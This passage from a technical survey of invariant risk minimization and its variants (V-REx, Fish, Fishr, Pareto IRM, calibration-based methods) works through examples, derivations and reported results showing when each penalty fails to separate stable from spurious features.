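A small example shows why equal risks might help there. Suppose a model must give the same prediction for two kinds of input, one with outcome 0 and one with outcome 1, because it is too simple to distinguish them. The second kind makes up 60% of one training environment and 80% of the other. ERM predicts 0.7, and its squared error rises to 0.49 in an environment that has only the first kind. The risks are equal only if the model predicts 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 in any mixture. IRM provides no reason to depart from ERM when the relation between inputs and outcome is stable and only the mix of inputs changes.

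The three variants of Colored MNIST changed the proportions of the two classes, of particular digits, or of two shades of each color. Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random hyperparameter settings for each level of shift. At one strong level of shift in each variant, IRM never beat chance on the test environment, while V-REx did so in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the settings. Even V-REx failed in most settings, and finding the successful ones requires test data. When the shift was mild, V-REx succeeded in fewer settings than IRM because its test accuracy more often exceeded its training accuracy. Krueger and colleagues take this as a sign of a degenerate rule such as "not color", which is just as unstable as following the color.

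The timing of the penalty also matters. The best results came from raising its weight at about the time the network began to overfit. Raising it too early can lead to a constant prediction, as with IRM, and raising it too late has little effect because the network has already begun to memorize its training examples.

### When some environments are noisier

V-REx fails on the three-variable example, where $X_1$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X_2$, and the noise variance $s$ is 10 or 20. The stable predictor $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has risks of 10 and 20, while the spurious predictor $\hat{Y} = X_2$ has a risk of 1 in both environments. The spurious predictor's risk has both a lower average and a lower variance across environments, so V-REx ranks it above the stable one for every $\beta$. A predictor with weights $a$ on $X_1$ and $b$ on $X_2$ has equal risks only if $(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2$, the factor that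 multiplies $s$ in its risk, is zero, which requires $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. ERM puts a weight of 0.9375 on $X_2$, and the variance penalty pushes this weight toward 1.

Krueger and colleagues derive the same failure for a similar model. If only the noise in $X_2$ changes, equal risks force the weight on $X_2$ to zero, so V-REx selects the cause as the predictor. It selects the effect instead if only the noise in $Y$ changes. In one version of their simulations where the noise in $Y$ varied, the mean squared error of the estimated weights on the effects was 19.2 for REx and 0.10 for IRM.

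Equal risk is a sign of stability only when the environments are equally hard to predict. Even with good features, a medical model may make larger errors in a hospital with sicker patients. V-REx penalizes a difference in risk whether it comes from noisier outcomes or from a poor predictor, so it may lower accuracy in the easier hospital to equalize the risks.

One response is to subtract a baseline from each environment's risk before comparing the risks. Subtracting $s$ would solve the three-variable example, because the stable predictor's adjusted risk would be zero in both environments. But $s$ is the risk of the right predictor, which nobody knows in advance. Krueger and colleagues tried the variance of $Y$ instead, without success. In the example, that variance is $2s$, so the baseline favors the useless constant prediction 0, whose adjusted risk is zero in both environments, over $X_1$,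 whose adjusted risks are −10 and −20. The baseline also made REx worse in simulations where the noise in $Y$ was constant. In one, the error of the weights on the true causes rose from 0.001 to 0.82.

*Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains* (2020) uses a baseline that depends on the representation $\phi$. It trains one classifier $f_e$ on environment $e$ and another, $f_{-e}$, on all the other environments. The *regret* is the difference between their losses in $e$:

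$$\mathrm{Regret}^e(\phi) = R^e(f_{-e} \circ \phi) - R^e(f_e \circ \phi)$$

Both losses include the same unavoidable noise, so it cancels. In the three-variable example, $X_1$ has zero regret because its coefficient is 1 in both environments. The coefficients of $X_2$ are 0.952 and 0.976, which give regrets of 0.011 and 0.022. Regret is therefore lower for the right feature, but it favors that feature only weakly. If the objective is the total risk plus $\lambda$ times the total regret, $X_1$ gives a lower value than $X_2$ only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 840.

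### Matching average gradients

Other methods compare how each environment would change the network. Let $g_e = \nabla_\theta R^e(\theta)$ be the gradient of the risk in environment $e$ with respect to all the weights $\theta$. IRMv1, by contrast, uses only the gradient with respect to one fixed multiplier. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, penalize differences between the gradients:

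$$\lambda \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_e \left\| g_e - \bar{g} \right\|^2$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient. The reasoning is that a training step in environment $e$ turns $\theta$ into $\theta - \alpha g_e$. If all the gradients are equal, every environment leads to the same model. They call the method inter-environment gradient alignment, and measure the loss after one such step along $\bar{g}$.

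That last step is essential. In their linear example, $Y := X_1$ plus noise and $X_2 := eY$ plus noise, where $e$ is a number that differs between environments. Even at the right predictor, $\hat{Y} = X_1$, the gradient with respect to the weight on $X_2$ differs between environments. The gradients are equal only for $\hat{Y} = 2X_1$. The last step, with $\alpha = 0.5$, then halves the coefficient and gives the right predictor.

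The three-variable example is less fortunate. There the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial a} = -2s(1-a-b), \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial b} = -2s(2-a-2b) + 2b$$

They are the same for $s = 10$ and $s = 20$ only at $a = 0$, $b = 1$, so gradient alignment selects the effect $X_2$, as V-REx does. The final step slightly reduces the weight on $X_2$ but leaves the weight on $X_1$ at zero.

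Koyama and Yamaguchi tested gradient alignment on an extension of Colored MNIST in which a blue channel shows whether the label usually agrees with the digit or usually contradicts it. A predictor that uses only the digit is right 25% of the time in the worst environment. Gradient alignment reached 59.4%, compared with 43.0% for IRM and 17.6% for ERM, so it must have used the blue channel as well as the digit. The result supports looking for all stable information, not only features whose own distribution is stable.

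They also give a condition under which the best stable predictor minimizes the worst-case risk, even in nonlinear problems. Every environment must have a modified version in which the rest of the input adds no information about the outcome. For a photograph of a dog on grass, this could be the same dog in the same light in front of a green screen. If every possible environment showed animals in their natural habitats, the condition would fail, because the background would always help identify the animal.

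The method is hard to use with small batches, because their noisy gradients differ between environments even when the true gradients do not. Koyama and Yamaguchi could train good predictors only by using all the data at every step, which kept them from applying the method to larger image datasets.

### Agreement on direction

Parascandolo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, object to averaging gradients at all. They compare averaging to a logical OR, since a pattern that helps in just one environment can still change the weights. The result can be a patchwork of rules, each suited to a different environment. Their AND-mask updates a weight only if enough environments agree on the direction. As *SAND-mask* (2021) writes it, the mask for weight $j$ is

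$$\text{mask}_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \left|\sum_e \mathrm{sign}(g_{e,j})\right| \geq \tau m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ten environments and a threshold of $\tau = 0.8$, at least nine must agree.

Koyama and Yamaguchi ran the AND-mask on linear benchmark problems with five training environments. On one problem, the AND-mask had a test error of 0.01, compared with 0.23 for IRM and 0.37 for ERM. After they mixed the inputs with a matrix, its error rose to 0.50. The mask checks one weight at a time, so it works well when each input is either stable or spurious, but not when every input is a mixture of the two.

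Masking can also leave training stuck. At the ERM solution to the three-variable example, the gradient for the weight on $X_2$ is 0.625 in one environment and −0.625 in the other, while the gradient for the weight on $X_1$ is zero in both. The mask blocks the only possible update, so training stays at the spurious solution. Parascandolo and colleagues acknowledge that the AND-mask is unlikely to be practical for every application.

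Fish, by Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, rewards agreement instead of blocking disagreement. It minimizes

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_e R^e(\theta) - \gamma \, \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} g_i \cdot g_j$$

A small step along $-g_i$ changes the risk in environment $j$ by an amount proportional to $-g_i \cdot g_j$. If $g_i \cdot g_j$ is positive, the step lowers the risk in both environments.

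Maximizing the inner product directly requires second derivatives. Fish avoids them by training a copy of the network on one batch from each environment in turn, in random order, and then moving the original network part of the way toward the copy. Shi and colleagues prove that, for small steps, the difference between this update and an ordinary ERM update points in the direction that increases the inner product.

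They tested Fish on images of squares and ovals, where each training environment had its own pair of colors, one per shape. With ten environments, Fish identified the shapes in the test images with 100% accuracy, while ERM was at chance. When they grouped the training images at random instead of by environment, Fish was at chance too, so its success on this task depends on the environment labels, not just on the unusual updates. ERM also solved the task when there were 40 or more environments, presumably because there were too many color rules to memorize easily.

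Fish has trouble when there are many environments. On wildlife photographs from 324 camera locations, it scored 22.0 on a measure that averages accuracy over species, compared with 25.1 for ERM in the same experiments. Its shortcut is also meant to align the gradients of different environments, but evidently does not always do so. Shi and colleagues found that the inner product between these gradients rose during training on the colored shapes. But *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that on Colored MNIST and PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the angles between gradients fluctuated widely and Fish aligned them no better than ERM.

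### Matching the spread of gradients

Two environments can have the same average gradient even if single examples pull the network in very different directions. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, therefore match the variance of the gradients between examples. If $v_e$ lists this variance for each weight in environment $e$, and $\bar{v}$ is the average of $v_e$ over the environments, the penalty is

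$$\lambda \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_e \left\| v_e - \bar{v} \right\|^2$$

The variance of a gradient is closely related to the curvature of the loss, which describes how quickly the loss rises when the weights change. If the curvatures match, a small change to the weights that is harmless in one environment should be harmless in the others.

Fishr is also related to V-REx. In a classifier, the derivative of an example's loss with respect to the output bias is the predicted probability minus the label, so the average of its square is the mean squared error. Ramé and colleagues prove that, for the bias, matching gradient variances across environments means matching squared errors. This part of the penalty therefore has the same weakness as V-REx when the noise differs between environments. On Colored MNIST, Fishr reduced the squared difference between the training risks from 0.01 to 0.000004.

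Fishr reached a test accuracy of 71.2% on Colored MNIST with IRM's hyperparameters, compared with 67.2% for V-REx and 65.6% for IRM. Ramé and colleagues got 73.8% by computing the gradients only in the layers that extract features, but training accuracy was then 65.6%. A predictor that ignored color would be about equally accurate in training and test, so the gap suggests that the network partly used color in reverse, which happens to help in this test. On larger networks, they compute the gradient variances only in the final layer, and training on PACS then takes about 3% longer than with ERM.

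### Total variation and learned penalty weights

Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, connect IRM to total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its range. Engineers use it to remove noise from images without blurring the edges. Lai and Wang show that, under certain conditions, IRM's penalty is a squared form of total variation, applied to the risk as a function of the classifier $w$. They propose an absolute-value form instead:

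$$\min_\Phi \; \mathbb{E}_w\left[R(w \circ \Phi)\right] + \lambda \left(\mathbb{E}_w\left[\left|\nabla_w R(w \circ \Phi)\right|\right]\right)^2$$

The classifier varies with the environment here, so the expectations amount to averages over environments. If the gradients in two environments are 0 and 4, the average of their squares is 8, but the square of their average size is 4, which is also the result for gradients of 2 and 2. The new penalty therefore penalizes one large violation less heavily.

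Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, learn the penalty weight $\lambda$ during training. They use one set of parameters to minimize the whole objective and another to adjust the weight to strengthen the penalty, and report better results than with the earlier total-variation method "in most situations". Learning the weight could save a hyperparameter search, but it doesn't change which predictors have zero penalty. Both forms of the penalty are zero exactly when every gradient is zero, so neither penalizes a spurious predictor that meets this condition.

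*TIF* (2025), which detects Android malware as it changes over time, modifies the IRMv1 penalty by giving each environment its own multiplier instead of a shared one. The multipliers start at 1 and change during training, which could weaken the test for invariance. In the simplified digit example with color as the only feature, multipliers of 0.6 and 0.8 would each be optimal in their own environment, so both gradients would be zero.

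*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) applies the penalty on differences between average gradients to distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The paper defines an invariant predictor as one with equal losses in all environments, which is the V-REx criterion. Equal gradients do not guarantee equal losses, because noise in one environment can add a constant to its loss without changing the gradient.

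The table lists what each method compares and where it is known to fail.

| Method | What it compares | Known failure conditions |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | Risks | Noise in the outcome differs between environments |
| Regret | Losses with and without training on the environment | Weak signal if a spurious coefficient changes little |
| Gradient alignment | Average gradients | Unequal noise, small batches |
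| AND-mask | Signs of average gradients | Mixed inputs, stalled training |
| Fish | Inner products of average gradients | Many environments, gradients that stay unaligned |
| Fishr | Variances of gradients between examples | Partly shares V-REx's problem with unequal noise |
| Total-variation IRM | Size of the gradient for the final classifier | Spurious predictors with zero gradient |

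## A two-bit problem where the practical penalty fails

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces Colored MNIST to two binary features and shows that no predictor mixing digit and color has a zero IRMv1 penalty, but that some do if fewer labels are flipped. The paper concludes that IRMv1 does not measure the invariance that defines IRM, because it checks only whether multiplying the prediction by a constant would improve it, not whether another classifier on the same features, possibly a nonlinear one, would do better.

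### The extra solution

Let the outcome $Y$ be −1 or 1 with equal probability. The feature $X_1$ (the digit) differs from $Y$ with a fixed probability $\alpha$, and $X_2$ (the color) differs from $Y$ with a probability that depends on the environment. The two features are independent given $Y$. The correlation between $X_1$ and $Y$ is $r = 1 - 2\alpha$, and the correlation between $X_2$ and $Y$ in environment $e$ is $\rho_e$.

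With squared error, the IRMv1 penalty for $f = aX_1 + bX_2$ is zero when $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[fY]$ in every environment. The correlation between the two features is $r\rho_e$, so the condition becomes

$$(a^2 + b^2 - ra) + \rho_e \, b(2ra - 1) = 0$$

The left side is a linear function of $\rho_e$. If it is zero at two different values of $\rho_e$, both $a^2 + b^2 - ra$ and $b(2ra - 1)$ must be zero, so either $b = 0$ or $a = 1/(2r)$. With $b = 0$, the remaining solutions are $a = 0$, which always predicts 0, and $a = r$, which is the invariant predictor. With $a = 1/(2r)$,

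$$b^2 = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4r^2}$$

This is positive when $r^2 > 1/2$, that is, when $\alpha$ is below about 0.1464 (or above 0.8536, where the digit usually disagrees with the label). Colored MNIST has $\alpha = 0.25$, so it was too noisy for the problem to appear. Kamath and colleagues first found the extra solutions numerically and credit this formula to Bottou.

For $\alpha = 0.1$, the extra solution has $a = 0.625$ and $b = 0.331$, and its risk is $0.5 - 0.331\rho_e$. The table compares this solution with the invariant predictor and with ERM trained on two different pairs of environments.

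| Predictor | Weights on X1 and X2 | Risk, ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 0.8 and 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Extra solution | 0.625 and 0.331 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ERM, trained on ρ = 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.692 and 0.246 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| ERM, trained on ρ = 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.594 and 0.367 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.85 |

The invariant predictor and the extra solution both have zero penalty, so IRMv1 with a very large penalty weight selects whichever has the lower training risk. In both pairs of training environments, that is the extra solution, but its risk rises to 0.76 when the color reverses.

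Adding environments does not remove this solution. It makes both parts of the condition zero for every possible $\rho_e$, so its penalty is zero even with infinitely many environments and unlimited data. New environments can only change which zero-penalty predictor has the lowest average risk, and this solution has the lowest as long as the average $\rho_e$ is above about 0.42. An environment where color is unreliable therefore helps only if it brings the average below that threshold.

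The problem occurs with the logistic loss, which is standard for classification, as well as with squared error. For the logistic loss, similar solutions exist when $\alpha$ is below about 0.077.

### What a single multiplier misses

The extra solution gives an output of 0.956 when both features are 1 and 0.294 when only the digit is 1. The other two outputs are the negatives of these. IRM requires the average outcome at each output to be the same in every environment, but here it differs between environments.

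| Output | Average outcome, ρ = 0.6 | Average outcome, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.976 |
| 0.294 | 0.385 | 0 |

In the first environment, the higher output is slightly too high and the lower one is too low. In the second, the errors are reversed. Multiplying both outputs by the same number would reduce one error and increase the other, and at a multiplier of 1 the two effects balance exactly. An unrestricted classifier could change 0.294 to 0.385 in one environment and to 0 in the other, which would show that the representation is not invariant.

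Kamath and colleagues prove that replacing the single multiplier with a linear classifier of any dimension does not change which predictors are accepted. These include every predictor that is invariant in IRM's sense, but in the two-bit problem with $\alpha = 0.1$ they also include some that are not. Only nonlinear classifiers can rule those out.

### Worse than ordinary training, but not always

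Whether IRMv1 does worse than ERM depends on the training environments. The extra solution is the predictor that ERM would learn if the average color correlation were 0.66. If the actual average is between 0.42 and 0.66, ERM relies less on color than the extra solution does, so IRMv1 makes the predictor worse. Kamath and colleagues use correlations of 0.5 and 0.6, which fall in this range, and show that reliance on color grows with the penalty weight. (Their reported test loss for ERM corresponds to a risk of 0.56, but recomputing it from their predictor gives 0.61, which doesn't change the ranking.) With correlations of 0.6 and 0.8, IRMv1 still selects the wrong predictor, but it improves on ERM.

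The failure in this example affects the size of the predictions but not their sign. All four predictors in the table give the digit more weight than the color, so they follow the digit and are right 90% of the time in every environment. This is true of the extra solution for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.1464, because $b$ is always smaller than $a$. A test that measures only accuracy would therefore miss the failure.

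Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with these settings, using 100 random choices of hyperparameters and training split for each method. On the original dataset, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. On the new version, the two were about the same. In theory, IRMv1 should do worse there, but real networks read digits imperfectly and may not reach the global minimum. IRMv1's disadvantage was easier to see in a network that processed digit and color separately, and most visible when color was the stable feature.

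### Comparing risks instead

V-REx, which penalizes the variance of the risks between environments, does find the invariant predictor here. The part of the risk that depends on the environment is $2b\rho_e(ra - 1)$, so the risks are equal only if $b = 0$ or $a = 1/r$. In the second case the risk is

$$\frac{1}{r^2} - 1 + b^2$$

which is at least 0.56 for $\alpha = 0.1$. Among predictors with $b = 0$, the best is $0.8X_1$, with a risk of 0.36. V-REx with a very large penalty therefore selects $0.8X_1$.

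The penalty does have to be large. In the environments with correlations of 0.6 and 0.8, the extra solution's risks have a variance of only 0.0011, so the penalty weight must exceed about 84 before V-REx selects the invariant predictor over it. V-REx's success also depends on both environments having the same share of flipped labels.

### Choosing the wrong invariant predictor

Even the full version of IRM can select a bad predictor when several are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two features, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, that take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average outcome is $0.3Z_1$ given $Z_1$ and $0.3Z_2$ given $Z_2$. No predictor that uses both features is invariant, so IRM must select one.

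A feature gives no information about the outcome when it is 0. $Z_1$ is 0 a third of the time in every environment, so the predictor $0.3Z_1$ has a constant risk of 0.94. $Z_2$ is 0 a fraction $q$ of the time, where $q$ varies by environment, and the risk of $0.3Z_2$ is $1 - 0.09(1 - q)$. In training, $q$ is 0.1 and 0.2, which gives risks of about 0.92 and 0.93. Both are below 0.94, so IRM selects $Z_2$. In a new environment where $Z_2$ is almost always 0, the risk of $0.3Z_2$ is close to 1, about the same as always predicting 0.

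The relation between $Z_2$ and the outcome never changed, so a stricter test of that relation would not help. Requiring the feature and the outcome to have the same joint distribution in all environments would select $Z_1$. But no feature can meet that condition if the proportions of the outcomes differ between environments, as they often do between hospitals.

IRM also assumes that invariance in training will extend to new environments. Kamath and colleagues describe a continuous range of environments in which the digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time for the first quarter of the range, and then the rate starts to change. Data from every environment in that first quarter would not reveal the later change. They prove that almost any two environments are enough for the full version of IRM if there are finitely many possible inputs and all the probabilities are analytic functions,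 which are so smooth that their values on a short interval determine the rest. For the single-multiplier version, their proof requires a continuum of training environments.

### Small sampling errors

Finite data cause a separate problem, because a predictor that is exactly invariant in the population is rarely exactly invariant in a sample. Suppose the digit's true correlation with the label is 0.5 in three environments, but the samples give 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498. The best multiplier for the digit then differs across the samples, so no nonzero multiple of the digit satisfies the invariance condition in all three.

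Kamath and colleagues tried such a case, with similarly small errors in the color correlations. The only predictor that still satisfied the single-multiplier condition was the one that predicts 0 for every input. IRMv1 penalizes violations of the condition instead of forbidding them, so the errors made little difference when the penalty weight was small. Above a certain weight, though, the solution abruptly became the zero predictor.

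This makes the penalty weight hard to set. A moderate penalty may be too weak to remove a spurious feature, as in the three-variable example from the first section, while a large one may remove the useful features too. In theory, one could increase the penalty slowly as the dataset grows. Kamath and colleagues also suggest accepting any classifier whose risk is within a small margin of the best in each environment, but leave open how to do this for unrestricted classifiers. *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021) also reports that IRMv1 can be unstable when the optimal regressor changes slightly, and can then generalize worse than ERM.

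### Pareto IRM

One response is to combine penalties that fail in different cases. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) treats the average risk, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty as three separate objectives. A predictor is Pareto optimal if no other predictor does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

The invariant predictor in the two-bit problem is not Pareto optimal when the only objectives are the average risk and the IRMv1 penalty. The extra solution also has zero penalty but a lower risk, so it achieves a lower IRMv1 objective at every penalty weight. It no longer dominates the invariant predictor when the V-REx penalty is added as a third objective, because that penalty is zero for the invariant predictor and positive for the extra solution.

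The algebra above shows why the combination works for squared error. A zero IRMv1 penalty requires $b = 0$ or $a = 1/(2r)$, and equal risks require $b = 0$ or $a = 1/r$. Since $a$ cannot have both values, $b$ must be 0. Chen and colleagues prove that in every two-bit problem of this kind, exactly the same predictors satisfy the combined conditions as satisfy the full version of IRM.

Their training method starts with ERM, then adjusts the weights of the three objectives at each step to approach a chosen balance between them. Unlike a sum with fixed weights, this method can in principle reach every Pareto-optimal solution. They tested it on the original Colored MNIST and on the version with fewer flipped labels.

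| Method | Test accuracy, original | Test accuracy, fewer flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Both penalties, fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| Pareto IRM | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Trained without the spurious correlation | 72.2% | 86.5% |

Most of the gain over IRMv1 comes from V-REx. Pareto IRM leads V-REx alone by less than one point on both datasets, and the standard deviations on the second are above one point. Adding the IRMv1 penalty with fixed weights lowered accuracy slightly, which suggests that the adaptive weights matter.

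Pareto IRM still needs a preferred balance between the objectives. Chen and colleagues mostly used preferences of 1 for the average risk, $10^{10}$ for the IRMv1 penalty and $10^{12}$ for the V-REx penalty, and reported that the results were not very sensitive to the choice. They also used the penalties to select among trained models. For IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, this selection raised accuracy in the worst environment from 9.9% to 24.2%, still far below chance.

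The method also has V-REx's difficulty with unequal noise. In the three-variable example, equal risks require using only the effect $X_2$, while a zero IRMv1 penalty requires not using it. No linear predictor satisfies both conditions, so the result depends on the balance chosen between them.

### Richer classifiers and a different condition

A more direct repair is to test the full condition. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) do this in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* by requiring calibration in every environment, meaning that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, among patients given a 90% chance of illness, 90% should be ill in each hospital. The extra solution fails this test because, where it outputs 0.294, the average outcome is 0.385 in one environment and 0 in the other.

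Wald and colleagues prove that any classifier calibrated in all training environments is invariant in IRM's sense. Conversely, adjusting the outputs of an invariant classifier can make it calibrated in all of them without increasing its squared error. They add a calibration penalty to the ordinary loss and report that this finds the invariant classifier in a two-bit scenario where IRMv1 fails. The ordinary loss is still necessary, because a constant prediction can be calibrated too. Calibration fixes the problem caused by checking only a single multiplier, but it doesn't help choose between $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ above, since both predictors are calibrated in every environment. It also doesn't remove sampling error, and checking calibration at each output level takes more data than checking one multiplier.

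The game between environments described in the Colored MNIST section also allows nonlinear classifiers, though it may cycle instead of settling. In *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, Yoshida and Naganuma (2024) compare five practical versions of IRM, and the game is the only one that does not fix the final multiplier at 1. They found that versions with similar test accuracy can differ considerably in how consistent their calibration is across environments.

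Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, keep the classifier simple and change the condition. They trace the failure of IRMv1 to the equation $\mathbb{E}[fY] = \mathbb{E}[f^2]$. Its right side can vary between environments, so satisfying the equation in every environment does not make either side equal across them. They instead require $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ to be equal across environments. In the two-bit problem, $\mathbb{E}[fY] = ra + \rho_e b$, so this requirement forces $b = 0$ and leaves $0.8X_1$ as the best predictor.

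They tested this on Colored MNIST with 10% of labels flipped. Color disagreed with the label in 0% of images in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Their method and IRMv1 had almost the same test accuracy (90% and 91%), but their method had a lower test risk (0.29 compared with 0.47). IRMv1 needed a more careful optimization method to achieve these results. With the usual penalty, it collapsed to predicting 0.

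The new condition works only if the distribution of outcomes is the same in every environment. In the three-variable example, the variance of $Y$ doubles between environments, and $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ for the correct predictor $\hat{Y} = X_1$ is 10 in one and 20 in the other. The condition therefore rules out the predictor that IRM finds.

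## A Gaussian model: how many environments are needed

The two-bit problem has a single spurious feature, and two environments are enough for the full version of IRM to reject it. Images and medical records can have hundreds of spurious features, and even an exact solution to IRM can fail if there are too few environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs in a simple model of classification.

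### The model

The label $y$ is 1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise. Given the label, the $d_c$ invariant features $z_c$ and the $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$ are Gaussian:

$$z_c \sim N(y\mu_c, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(y\mu_e, \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e)$$

The mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ vary. The learner is given only $x$, which mixes the two kinds of feature without losing information. Each environment supplies unlimited data, so only the number of environments is limited. The goal is to learn the optimal invariant predictor, which makes the best possible use of $z_c$ without relying on $z_e$.

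### The linear threshold

A solution is feasible if it meets IRM's constraint in every training environment. For linear $f$ and linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that with more than $d_e$ environments, barring coincidences in their means and variances, every feasible solution with a nonzero classifier ignores the spurious features. They also prove, in the same setting, that with $d_e$ or fewer environments whose means are linearly independent, some feasible solution uses spurious features and has a lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor, so IRM doesn't choose the invariant predictor.

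For example, suppose there are two spurious features, with means $(2, 0)$ in one training environment and $(0, 2)$ in the other, and one invariant feature with mean 1. All variances are 1 and the two labels are equally common. Given the label $y$, the projection of the spurious features onto the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ has mean $\sqrt{2}\,y$ and variance 1 in both environments. The best classifier for a Gaussian feature with mean $ym$ and variance $s^2$ multiplies it by $2m/s^2$, so the best multiplier here is $2\sqrt{2}$ in both environments.

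The table shows what happens in a test environment where the spurious mean is $(-2, 0)$.

| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84% | 84% |
| Projection | 92% | 8% |
| Both | 96% | 28% |

IRM selects the predictor in the last row. ERM with a linear classifier also selects it, because the two spurious features are symmetric in the pooled data. V-REx and the calibration penalty do not prevent this, since the label and these features have the same joint distribution in both training environments.

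A third training environment with mean $(2, 2)$ rules out the projection, because the best multiplier there is twice as large as in the first two. No other spurious direction works in all three environments, so IRM relies on the invariant feature. A third mean of $(1, 1)$ would not help, because it lies on the line through the first two and gives the same projection. A mean of $(1.1, 1)$ would help little in practice, because it changes the best multiplier only from 2.83 to 2.97, and a penalty of moderate weight may be too weak to rule out the projection over so small a difference.

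The same geometry explains the threshold. When the variances are equal, a spurious direction survives if it is perpendicular to every difference between the environments' means. With $E$ linearly independent means there are $E - 1$ independent differences, which leave $d_e + 1 - E$ directions. Ten environments and 100 spurious features leave 91 of them. (The theorem's formal conditions exclude equal variances, but the calculation for three environments above does not depend on them.)

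This result is sharper than the original linear theorem for IRM. With 100 inputs, only one of them invariant, it requires 100 environments instead of 200. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that with fewer environments, a predictor using only spurious features can be more accurate in training than the optimal invariant predictor, as in the second row of the table. In their simulations with unit variances, this typically remained true until the number of environments reached about $d_e - d_c$.

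They also ran IRM on data from the model, with three invariant and six spurious features. The invariant features gave 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8% as long as their means did not reverse. With up to six environments, IRM mostly behaved like ERM and failed when the means reversed. With more than six, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. This result required careful tuning of the penalty weight and learning rate, because training otherwise often collapsed to the ERM solution.

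### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

In nonlinear models, Arjovsky and colleagues had hoped that each new environment would likewise remove one degree of freedom. Rosenfeld and colleagues give a reason to doubt this by constructing a predictor that looks invariant in training but isn't. It works for any $f$ that loses no information:

1. Draw a ball around each training mean $\mu_e$, and another around $-\mu_e$, where the examples with label −1 cluster.
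2. If $z_e$ lies inside a ball, output only the invariant features $z_c$.
3. If $z_e$ lies outside all the balls, output both $z_c$ and $z_e$.
4. On top of this representation, use the classifier that ERM would learn from both kinds of feature.

Inside the balls this is the optimal invariant predictor, and outside them it is the ERM predictor. In high dimensions, nearly all samples from a Gaussian lie about $\sigma_e\sqrt{d_e}$ from its mean, so a slightly larger ball contains almost all of an environment's data. With a radius of $\sigma_e\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, where $\epsilon > 1$, the fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

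$$p = \exp\left(-\frac{d_e \min(\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon - 1)^2)}{8}\right)$$

The IRMv1 penalty comes only from those few points and is proportional to $p^2$, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly with dimension.

Suppose there are 100 spurious features with unit variance and two training environments, whose means are at right angles and each 20 units from the origin. With $\epsilon = 2$, the balls have a radius of 14.1 and miss fewer than four in a million training points. If the test environment has mean $-(\mu_1 + \mu_2)$, that mean is 20 units from the nearest center, so practically every test point falls outside the balls. The predictor then follows the reversed spurious features and, unless the invariant features are very strong, is wrong almost every time. But if the test mean were $-\mu_1$, the points would fall inside a ball and the predictor would do well. To cause a failure,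 a new environment's mean has to be far from all the training means and their mirror images.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, so a low penalty does not guarantee invariance in general. This predictor may even have a lower IRMv1 objective than the optimal invariant predictor. Using the spurious features on the points outside the balls can lower the risk by an amount proportional to $p$, while the penalty is proportional to the much smaller $p^2$. Telling the two predictors apart would take exponentially many samples. V-REx fails on the same construction, because only those rare points can make the risks differ between environments.

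But the theorem does not prove that training finds this predictor. To find it, a network would have to learn a sharp change of rule in a region with almost no data. One can also construct a predictor that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere against any method that sees only training data, including ERM. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in nonlinear problems, but the theorem does not support a claim that strong. On Colored MNIST, networks trained with IRM did far better than those trained with ERM, although with settings that were hard to choose without test data. In slides on the paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues leave open whether limiting the complexity of the representation would help.

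### Getting by with fewer environments

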